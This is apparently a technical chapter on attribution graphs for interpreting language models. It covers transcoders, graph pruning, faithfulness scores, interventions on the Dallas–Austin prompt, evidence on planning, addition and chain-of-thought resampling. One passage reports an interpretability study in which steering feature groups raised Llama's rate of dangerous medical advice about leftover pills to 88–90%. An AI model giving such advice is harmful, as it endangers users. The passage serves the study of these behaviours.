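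The program calculates all of a target's incoming edges in one backward pass. It places the target's input direction at the target's location, carries it backwards through the frozen model, and compares the result with what each earlier node wrote. The amount of computation grows with the number of targets, so the *circuit-tracer* command line includes at most 7,500 features unless the user changes the limit. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly calculate the incoming edges of the nodes with the most influence so far.

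### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along every path, direct or indirect. They replace the edge weights with their absolute values and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the matrix of total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

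The first term covers paths of one step, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on.

A small invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows how this works. The output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "Texas" feature, 10% directly from the token "Dallas", and 30% from error nodes. The "Texas" feature gets 75% of its input from "Dallas" and 25% from error nodes. The influence of each source on "Austin" is

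Dallas: 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55

Errors: 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45

The algorithm ranks all nodes by influence and keeps the highest until they account for 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. With these settings, a graph typically keeps a tenth of its nodes and about one edge in 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, it can keep nodes that suppress the answer as well as nodes that promote it. The signs of the original edges distinguish the two.

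*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule and drops every edge below a fixed size, even if the edge lies on an important route.

### What the two scores measure

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone, without starting at an error node. In the invented graph it is 0.55. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of direct input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more. The output "Austin" has a share of 0.70 and "Texas" a share of 0.75. Counting only these two nodes, with weights of 1 and 0.6, the score is

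(1 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6 ≈ 0.72

The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely because errors enter at every step of a path. If 80% of the input at each step comes from non-error nodes, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence free of errors, and a four-step path keeps only 0.8⁴ = 41%. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that the PLT and CLT graphs had similar completeness scores (0.78 and 0.80) but very different replacement scores (0.37 and 0.61). The longer paths in PLT graphs probably explain much of this difference.

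Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves out more of the computation. This lowers the completeness score, because the pruned nodes then count as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the default setting cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.70.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base that differ in how they choose which features to activate. In the table, the two scores are averages over 100 prompts, while the variance not reconstructed comes from a separate measurement on held-out text:

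| Rule for choosing active features | Active features per token | Variance not reconstructed | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

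Even in the best of these graphs, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. With ten features per layer, the reconstruction left around 5–12% unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Intermediate results often become readable in a model's middle layers, so the errors may be largest where researchers most want to see the features.

A higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. The JumpReLU version reconstructed activations worst but had the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others reports that extra training made GPT-2's replacement model match the original's next-token predictions more closely but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Both scores measure how much of the graph runs through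 features. Testing whether the original model uses the same routes requires interventions.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Early layers contain many features for particular words, and late layers contain many features that promote a particular output, with labels such as "say Austin" or "say a capital". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

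Transcoders often split one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers combined the three features into one supernode.

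The weight of the edge between two supernodes is the sum of the contributions from the source features, averaged over the target features. Target features that get most of their input from outside their own supernode count for more in this average.

Grouping features involves judgement, because the right groups depend on what the researcher wants to explain. A researcher who already expects a "Texas" step could assemble one from loosely related features. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk in their study of Claude by fixing the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

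### The Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B

Neuronpedia hosts a *circuit-tracer* graph of Gemma 2 2B processing the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which has 11 tokens, including a marker for the start of the text. The graph uses per-layer transcoders with about 16,000 features each. Before pruning, it has one error node for each of the model's 26 layers at each token, or 26 × 11 = 286 in total.

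The program starts from the output "Austin" and finds the features that raised its score, then the features that activated those, and so on back to the prompt's tokens. Lin summarises the main route as Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. This is a simplification, since "capital" is already in the prompt and the model doesn't need to find Texas to represent it.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku separates the routes more clearly. One runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and they meet at features for "say Austin". The shortcut goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through "Texas". In the invented graph above, the route through "Texas" carries 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the influence on the answer, and the shortcut carries 0.10.

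#### Testing the graph

To intervene on a feature, a researcher changes its activation from z to z′ and adds the difference, W_dec(z′ − z), to the output of the original MLP. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Lin tried this on Gemma 2 2B:

| Intervention | Answer | What the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | Austin |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany | The capital of some other state |
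| Suppress "capital" | Texas | Something related to Texas that isn't its capital |
| Add "California" | Sacramento | The capital of California |

All three interventions support the graph. "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence, because any other state capital would have fitted as well as "Albany".

The answer "Albany" also shows that any shortcut from Dallas was too weak to keep "Austin" the top answer during the intervention, but not how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run. Lin suppressed the features by steering against them, and steering strongly away from "Texas" could directly lower the score of "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues likewise often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual values before the output changed, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

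Lindsey and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps in Claude. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. These selective effects are good evidence for two separate routes.

Some of these checks are less demanding than they look. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its output again at each one could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precalculated values up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, a feature's direct effect on the next feature agrees with the graph almost automatically, because both come from the same linear calculation. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, suppressing A will weaken B more or less by construction, so the real test is whether C and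 the final answer also change.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and compared the resulting change in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put every effect in the right order. A graph is therefore a useful guide to which experiments to run, but any particular edge can still be wrong.

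In their review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their coauthors compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. The Dallas graph can show how the model reached "Austin" on this prompt, but not how the model stores state capitals in general or whether it would use the same steps for Oakland.

### Graphs made of raw neurons

The same approach can work without transcoders, because an MLP's own neurons also read from and write to the residual stream. Neurons need no extra training and reproduce the MLP exactly, so the graph needs no error nodes. This makes them attractive for large models that have no public transcoders.

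Neurons do bring back the problem of dividing credit. In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two readings of its input x:

value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to max(0, x). If the first factor is 2 and the second is 3, the value is 6, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. A neuron graph therefore needs an additional rule for sharing the credit between the two factors.

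Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found neurons clearly worse than either kind of transcoder, even after setting weak neuron activations to zero. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons. This November 2026 study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

Researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so about one activation in 13 was enough for most of its performance. But an average over ordinary text can hide larger drops in performance on particular tasks, so a researcher who wants to trace a calculation should check that the model can still do it with the weak activations removed.

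Next, the researchers grouped each neuron's strong activations by their causes and their effects on later neurons, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. On this view, a neuron that responds to several topics can still be a usable node if the graph shows which mode is active.

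AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model with the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.
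- **Writing new examples.** The descriptions helped to produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result matters most for tracing because it shows that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the model gets from a neuron. Detection against random text is an easier test, since a description of the general topic might be enough to pass. A vague description of a "Texas" neuron could pass without distinguishing the state from its cities, a distinction that matters in the Dallas graph.

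These results weaken the case that researchers must train new features before studying a model's computation. They don't directly contradict the earlier comparison, which used different models and judged neurons by different standards. Tigges and colleagues judge neurons mainly by their strong activations and their role in the network, which are also the properties that matter in a graph. But even when each neuron is described well, the graph may be hard to read, because it may contain many more neurons than it would transcoder features.

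### Explaining where attention looks

All the graphs above leave out part of the computation because their attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model took information from that word. In smaller models, a known kind of attention head picks out a word that previously followed the current one.

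An explanation has to account for the score that the head gives to "Sally". With normalisation frozen, the query and the key behind this score are both sums of contributions from features. If query-side feature i has activation aᵢ, key-side feature j has activation bⱼ, and Mᵢⱼ measures how well their directions match in a given head, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ

plus terms for errors and constants. Suppose "the current word is Aunt" has an activation of 2, "the previous word was Aunt" has an activation of 3 at "Sally", and their match is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Neither feature would add anything to this term without the other, so the explanation has to name the pair.

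If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs to consider for every pair of positions. A high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because high scores at other positions reduce that weight. Several heads may also share one function, in which case no single head gives a clear explanation.

OpenMOSS addresses this with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces attention layers with sparse, more interpretable units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. OpenMOSS calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. In the Dallas graph that Lin and colleagues show for Qwen3-1.7B, triangles represent Lorsa units and circles represent transcoder features.

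Selecting a triangle shows which positions the unit attends to and which features caused it to attend there. The display ranks both single features and query–key pairs by their contribution. In the Dallas graph, a researcher can therefore examine why a unit at "is" attends to "Dallas", as well as what information it moves from there. If the query side contains a feature for "state" or "capital", that would suggest the unit attends to a place because the question calls for one. To test this, the researcher could suppress that feature and let the attention pattern change. This should shift the unit's attention away from "Dallas" and change the answer.

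## What attribution graphs have shown and where they mislead

Most published graphs of open-weight models explain a single word at the end of a short prompt. The best-tested findings concern factual recall and tasks where the model must prepare for a later word. Graphs of addition have been less successful. They can be accurate for one prompt and still give the wrong idea of how the model adds in general.

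### Recalling a fact that the prompt leaves out

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, went beyond the single Dallas example and built graphs for 100 prompts of the same form in Gemma 2 2B. Half asked for the capital of a US state and half for the capital of another country. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, grouped and labelled the features. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one group of features represented the state or country that the prompt did not name. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini failed to group suitable features, and in the third, no suitable features remained after pruning.

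GPT-5 mini's input included the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions when it named the groups. It can also identify Dallas as a city in Texas, so it could have named a group "Texas" based on the prompt rather than the group's features. The researchers therefore intervened on the groups. Setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had originally answered incorrectly.

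In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a more specific test on the same model. They suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the second entity's answer appeared in the model's continuation. As a control, they repeated each swap with an equal number of unrelated features from the same layers.

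| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo tested whether the labelled features worked only because they had more influence in the graph. They picked the most influential features regardless of label, up to the same total influence, and these redirected only 4.2% of the state capital swaps.

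In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, without pushing the model towards any particular alternative. Suppression of the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct.

A single attempt at a fixed strength would succeed less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. They searched similarly with the random features, so the comparison is fair. The combinations could also include features for the answer, and amplifying "Austin" directly can produce "Austin" whether or not the model normally goes through Texas. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the labels are right, but weaker evidence that the model takes the two-step route.

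In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using graphs made of neurons. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that promotes the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Both changes fit the labels, but "Austin" remained the top answer in the first experiment, so either the group was incomplete or the model had another route to the answer.

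### Planning a later word

A model may represent a word long before writing it without having planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling an internal representation a plan:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at some later position, beyond the next token.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that make the later one fit.

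The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation might later cause it to write "Austin". That would meet the first condition. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect that prediction.

To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, although "a" is more common in English. The results depended strongly on size:

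| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Many active in both cases |

The smaller models sometimes worked out the later word but failed to make the earlier words agree with it. In a similar task about numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

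Setting the features for the planned word to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, while multiplying random features did not. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because models choose "a" by default.

One simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an". But when the researchers changed that feature and held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through other features, such as those for "say an". Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also planned in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be treated as one word.

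These are plans of one or two words. To look for longer plans, the researchers had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets. Qwen3-14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs contained features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. Replacing these with features for another sound made the model rhyme with that sound in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition.

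The second condition was not met. When the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. The altered words therefore made the rhyme little or no easier to reach, though they should have helped if the model had been preparing for it. In a few couplets, the researchers did find features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Steering with these features sometimes led models to write a whole fitting phrase, more often in the larger models.

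Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found that it represented "rabbit" before starting the second line of a couplet, and that changing this representation changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Size is one possible reason for the difference. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning, because the training text supplies the right "an" even when the model would have predicted "a". Reinforcement learning might reward planning more, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

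*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information a probe can detect about a future word from positions where patching changes that word. It concludes that whether patching changes the word depends on the model's scale and architecture, and that detecting the information with a probe does not guarantee it.

### How automatic labels work

Labelling a graph by hand takes one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues, so large studies need automation. In their pipeline, GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. Labelling a heavily pruned graph this way costs about five cents.

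Birardi and Paulo instead use fixed rules for the grouping. In their method, called probe prompting, they run four or five variations of the original prompt and record where each feature is most active. They don't train probes in the usual sense. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", which could mean it detects that word. On the other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", and its highest value came just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

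ADAG describes each neuron by its causes and effects. It estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then compares two neurons with the harmonic mean of their similarity on inputs, a, and on outputs, b:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions therefore tend to end up in separate groups. The program averages this similarity over many prompts before forming the groups.

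#### Scoring the labels

ADAG scores a description of a group by having a second model use it to predict the group's inputs or outputs, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 for inputs and 0.648 for outputs. Descriptions by language models averaged 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for outputs, but these descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, which gives the models an advantage.

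Patel and colleagues used two recognition tests. In the first, a judge picks which one of ten features belongs to a group. In the second, a judge picks which five of ten texts activate the group's features. On 15 graphs with human labels, human-made groups scored 66.6% on the first test and 81.8% on the second, while automatic groups of similar size scored 80.8% and 81.7%.

The automatic groups may have led on the first test partly because GPT-5 mini formed them from written descriptions of features, and the judge matches groups to descriptions of the same kind. The two methods did equally well on the second test, which uses the texts themselves. Birardi and Paulo also cite earlier work in which features from a randomly initialised model got label scores similar to those from a trained one. A good score can therefore mean only that a feature responds to a recognisable pattern in text.

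Interventions test something closer to a graph's purpose. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect 49 other states' prompts to "Austin", using feature groups made either by people or automatically for the Dallas side of the swap. The swap worked for 38 states with the human-made groups, 40 with the automatic ones, and none with random features.

### Addition and the problem of broken geometry

Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. The groups again passed the recognition tests, with 87% on the first and 70% on the second (chance is 10% and 50%). But only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after something on the surface of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and many others after the number they promoted.

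In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found one pathway that estimates a sum and another that computes its last digit. Gemma 2 2B may add differently, so its graphs won't necessarily contain the same pathways. Even so, labels such as "digit tokens" don't explain how a model gets from two numbers to their sum.

Better labels might not be enough. In their 2025 review of the method, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show what look like entries in a lookup table.

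The circular part of a helix is enough to show the difference. Place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36° apart. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, a model could add the angles for 6 and 9:

216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 180°

The digit at 180° is 5, which is correct. The same operation works for every pair of digits. A lookup table would instead have different features for different pairs, such as one that promotes answers ending in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

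Transcoder training favours features that each represent one combination of numbers over features that represent coordinates on a circle. It penalises active features, and a circle coordinate is non-zero for almost every number, while a feature for one combination is usually off. Training also doesn't reward keeping neighbouring numbers close together, so the transcoder can match the MLP's output on each problem but break the circle into unrelated features.

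The graph for 36 + 59 alone doesn't show whether the table comes from the model or the transcoder. Researchers usually address this by comparing activations across many sums, looking for the circle directly, and intervening on it. Rotating the representation of one number by 36° should raise the last digit of the answer by one, whatever the other number is. The review also suggests training new kinds of replacement model that preserve such shapes.

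### One prompt at a time

Each graph covers a single prompt, so the review suggests merging graphs from related prompts to find what they share. ADAG does something similar by grouping neurons across a dataset.

Arora and colleagues applied this to a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice. In it, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. They traced the prompt and variations of it, then looked for groups that explained when the model gave harmful answers.

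One group, active on the word "pills", had more influence in the versions where harmful answers were rarer (a correlation of −0.70). Switching it off in the original prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent. Another group responded to "ridiculous", and doubling its activations raised the rate to 90%. The first group's influence also varied with the harm rate across prompts, so the result is less likely to depend on one wording, though it still covers only one kind of request.

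### Error nodes and frozen attention

According to the review, error nodes are in many cases so common that they block the important paths. Larger or better transcoders can reduce the errors, and so can changing when the graph is made sparse. In the review's GPT-2 experiments, it worked best to train transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then prune the surplus. If a path remains blocked, patching the original activations can show whether the missing part matters, but not what it represents.

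Attribution graphs also can't explain why a model attends to a particular position, because they hold attention patterns fixed. In the Qwen3 couplets, the graph can show features for a rhyming sound moving from the end of the first line to the second, but not why the model attended to the end of the first line at that point. Hanna and Ameisen had to test this with separate interventions, which indicated that features for "near the end of a line" directed attention to the end of the previous one.

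The attention features described earlier are one remedy. Another is to let attention change during interventions, as Birardi and Paulo did. They suspect that some of their swaps failed because the graphs were built with attention frozen.

### Labels that fit the researcher's expectations

Hanna and Ameisen set a rule for which features counted as planning-related, to avoid assembling a plan out of loosely related ones. A feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have that word in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. They could then apply the rule to every prompt and compare the selected features with random ones.

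Fixed rules can also overfit. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how sensitive the results were to those thresholds. They developed the method on state capitals, then applied it unchanged to books, products and paintings. The much lower success rate on paintings may be due to the rules, the transcoders or the model's knowledge.

Automatic labelling also makes it easy to search many graphs and keep only the striking ones. Patel and colleagues screened 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, reviewed ten by hand and presented two. In one, Gemma had to complete the name of an Academy Award, and separate groups for animation, documentaries and other film categories were active together. This suggests that the model promoted several continuations at once, but without interventions the graph doesn't show that the model compared them.

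### Different graphs of the same computation

Two sets of features can describe the same model differently because their training started from different random values. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much of an attribution graph stays the same when these starting values change. It used SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open-weight model, so the exact numbers may not apply to transcoders.

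Li tried to rebuild one graph from the features of a second training run. Matching features one to one recovered 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edges. Matching each feature to a combination of several from the other run recovered 57%. The two runs had therefore learned related information but divided it differently among their features.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from leaving out inactive features. Li rebuilt the part of the graph that involved only active features, recovering 85% of it from everything in the second run but only 47% from that run's active features. Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the cutoff for being active. A feature missing from a graph may therefore have been just below the threshold in that particular set of features.

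A graph can resemble a known circuit and still be wrong. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), two methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with ones known from interventions, but one method's circuits reproduced the model's behavior less well. The paper recommends measuring faithfulness directly, by removing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task.

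### How well graphs predict interventions

Interventions that test an attribution graph have to be run in the original model. A test inside the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains in a study of an image generator.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a larger test than the one on 20 prompts in which Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72. It covers the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 graphs of conversations. The predicted direction of the effect was correct for nearly 100% of edges overall and for at least 95% in every graph. Edges with larger predicted effects also tended to have larger actual effects, but this relationship weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. The test provides little evidence about weak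 edges, whose direction is harder to predict.

Li found much larger errors when the measure was the exact change in each feature. Many SAEs keep only the k features with the highest scores at each position and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. Their activations are then

(5, 3, 0)

If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature overtakes it and the activations become

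(5, 0, 2.9)

An ordinary graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts (5, 2.8, 0). This gives the correct change in score but misses almost all of the change in activations.

In the main pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected 84% of the time. The graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Selecting the top features again after adding the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121. For SAEs that keep every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075, so most of the error comes from the selection rule.

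The correction gave a better account of the features but made predictions of the model's output worse. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the right form of a verb. The average error was 0.146 with the ordinary graph, 0.285 with the corrected one, and 0.237 when predicting no change at all. This can happen because features that enter or leave the selection cause large jumps in the SAE's description, while the SAE's reconstruction error cancels much of this in the real activation.

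Graph estimates are also more accurate for smaller interventions. When Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it, the ordinary graph's median error fell to 0.017. Steering features at several times their usual strength is far outside the range where these estimates are most reliable.

### What the formal results prove

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how far a transcoder or SAE can differ from the model when someone rewords the input. They prove that their procedure gives a valid upper bound on the mismatch at one layer. They don't prove that mechanistic explanations are impossible, despite the title.

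For a transcoder TC, they look for a number δ such that

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every entry, for all activations h in a set H

The set H is a box around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce at that layer. Suppose an activation is a single number h between 1 and 3, the MLP returns h, and the transcoder returns 0.8h + 0.1. If the original sentence has h = 1, a test on that sentence alone would find a mismatch of only 0.1. At h = 3 the mismatch is 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.5.

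A real layer has too many possible activations to check one by one, so the program passes the whole box of them through both networks at once and rounds outwards wherever it can't calculate the result exactly. This gives an upper limit on the mismatch, which may be higher than the true maximum. A separate search for bad cases gives a lower limit on that maximum. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so rounding alone doesn't explain the growing mismatch.

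The guarantee depends on how the researchers chose the box. The box covers activations between and around those of the paraphrases, including some that perhaps no sentence produces. This matters for the paper's opening example, in which features related to growing a pathogen disappear after a synonym swap. According to the appendix, the researchers got the activation for this example by searching inside the box rather than from a reworded sentence.

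The proof also treats each layer separately. For it to cover a whole model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the next layer's box, and the boxes are still too small for that. Most of the results are for GPT-2.

Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing in five open-weight models. With Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, replacing one word with a synonym left about 14 or 15 of the 20 in place, averaged over layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about nine. The features may have changed partly because the model's own computation did. Ladner and Althoff report that even single-synonym changes altered the underlying model's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

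Special training reduced the guaranteed mismatch for one GPT-2 SAE by about 90%, so part of the problem can be fixed. The mismatch mainly limits how well attribution graphs generalise, because error nodes correct it only for the original prompt, not for a paraphrase.

### The grade of claim a tested graph supports

An untested graph reaches at most grade 2 on the four-grade checklist for decoded states. Its features may carry real information about Texas, provided the label holds on new text and simpler cues don't explain it. The edges are calculated on the replacement model, so they can't substitute for an intervention.

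A graph can support grade 3 once interventions in the original model produce the specific answer the graph predicts and matched controls don't. The "Texas" step in Gemma 2 2B and the features that lead Qwen3-14B to choose "an" meet most of this standard. It is reasonable to say that these states can influence the answer on these prompts. In Qwen3's couplets, the evidence supports an influence on the final rhyme but not a plan that shapes the whole line.

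Grade 4, the claim that the model uses the state in ordinary runs, requires interventions that stay closer to natural activations. For example, a researcher could record the "Texas" and "California" features on the Dallas and Oakland prompts and swap them at their recorded values, without amplification. To complete the evidence, the researcher could also patch the whole activation at the same place and repeat the test with a method that doesn't use transcoders. Even then, the evidence would show only that Gemma used "Texas" to reach "Austin" on this prompt. A claim about how Gemma recalls capitals in general would require the same result across many cities and wordings.

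## Tracing influence through a long chain of thought

An attribution graph explains a single next token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Each token becomes input for all later ones, so a full account would need a graph for every token and a way to join the graphs. Joining them is difficult because the program usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, and that choice is not differentiable. Random sampling also means that another run on the same prompt may reach the same answer through a different chain of thought.

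Researchers therefore usually work with whole sentences or paragraphs. In some methods they vary only the text and observe what the model writes next, while in others they read or change its activations.

| Method | What it does | Looks inside the model? | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Regenerates the trace from a chosen point | No | A sentence's effect on the final answer |
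| Removal and rescoring | Deletes a sentence and recalculates the probability of the remaining text | No, but it needs token probabilities | The sentence's effect on that particular text |
| Attention suppression | Keeps the text but stops later tokens from attending to a sentence | Yes | How much later sentences draw on it |
| Gradient attribution | Calculates how small changes to a sentence's token vectors would affect later text | Yes | The same, for small changes |
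| Attribution graphs at selected tokens | Traces the features behind a few tokens in each sentence | Yes | Which internal features led to those tokens |
| Jacobian-lens trajectories | Reads activations as words throughout the trace | Yes | Which content is decodable at each stage |
| Activation ablation | Sets a sentence's activations to zero | Yes | Whether the answer depends on them |

### Resampling from a sentence onward

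Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect by having the model write many continuations from that point. In one set, the sentence stays in place. In the other, the model writes a new sentence there, and the researchers keep only replacements with a different meaning. If q(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with the original sentence, and p(a) the share with a replacement, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

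Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

This is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and it grows as they move apart.

In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. Five digits at four bits each suggest 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the answer is 19. The model began with the wrong idea, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal, and that chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal this effect, because the model has chosen a better method but has not yet carried it out. The researchers call sentences with such a large effect thought anchors. Most of them state a plan or express uncertainty.

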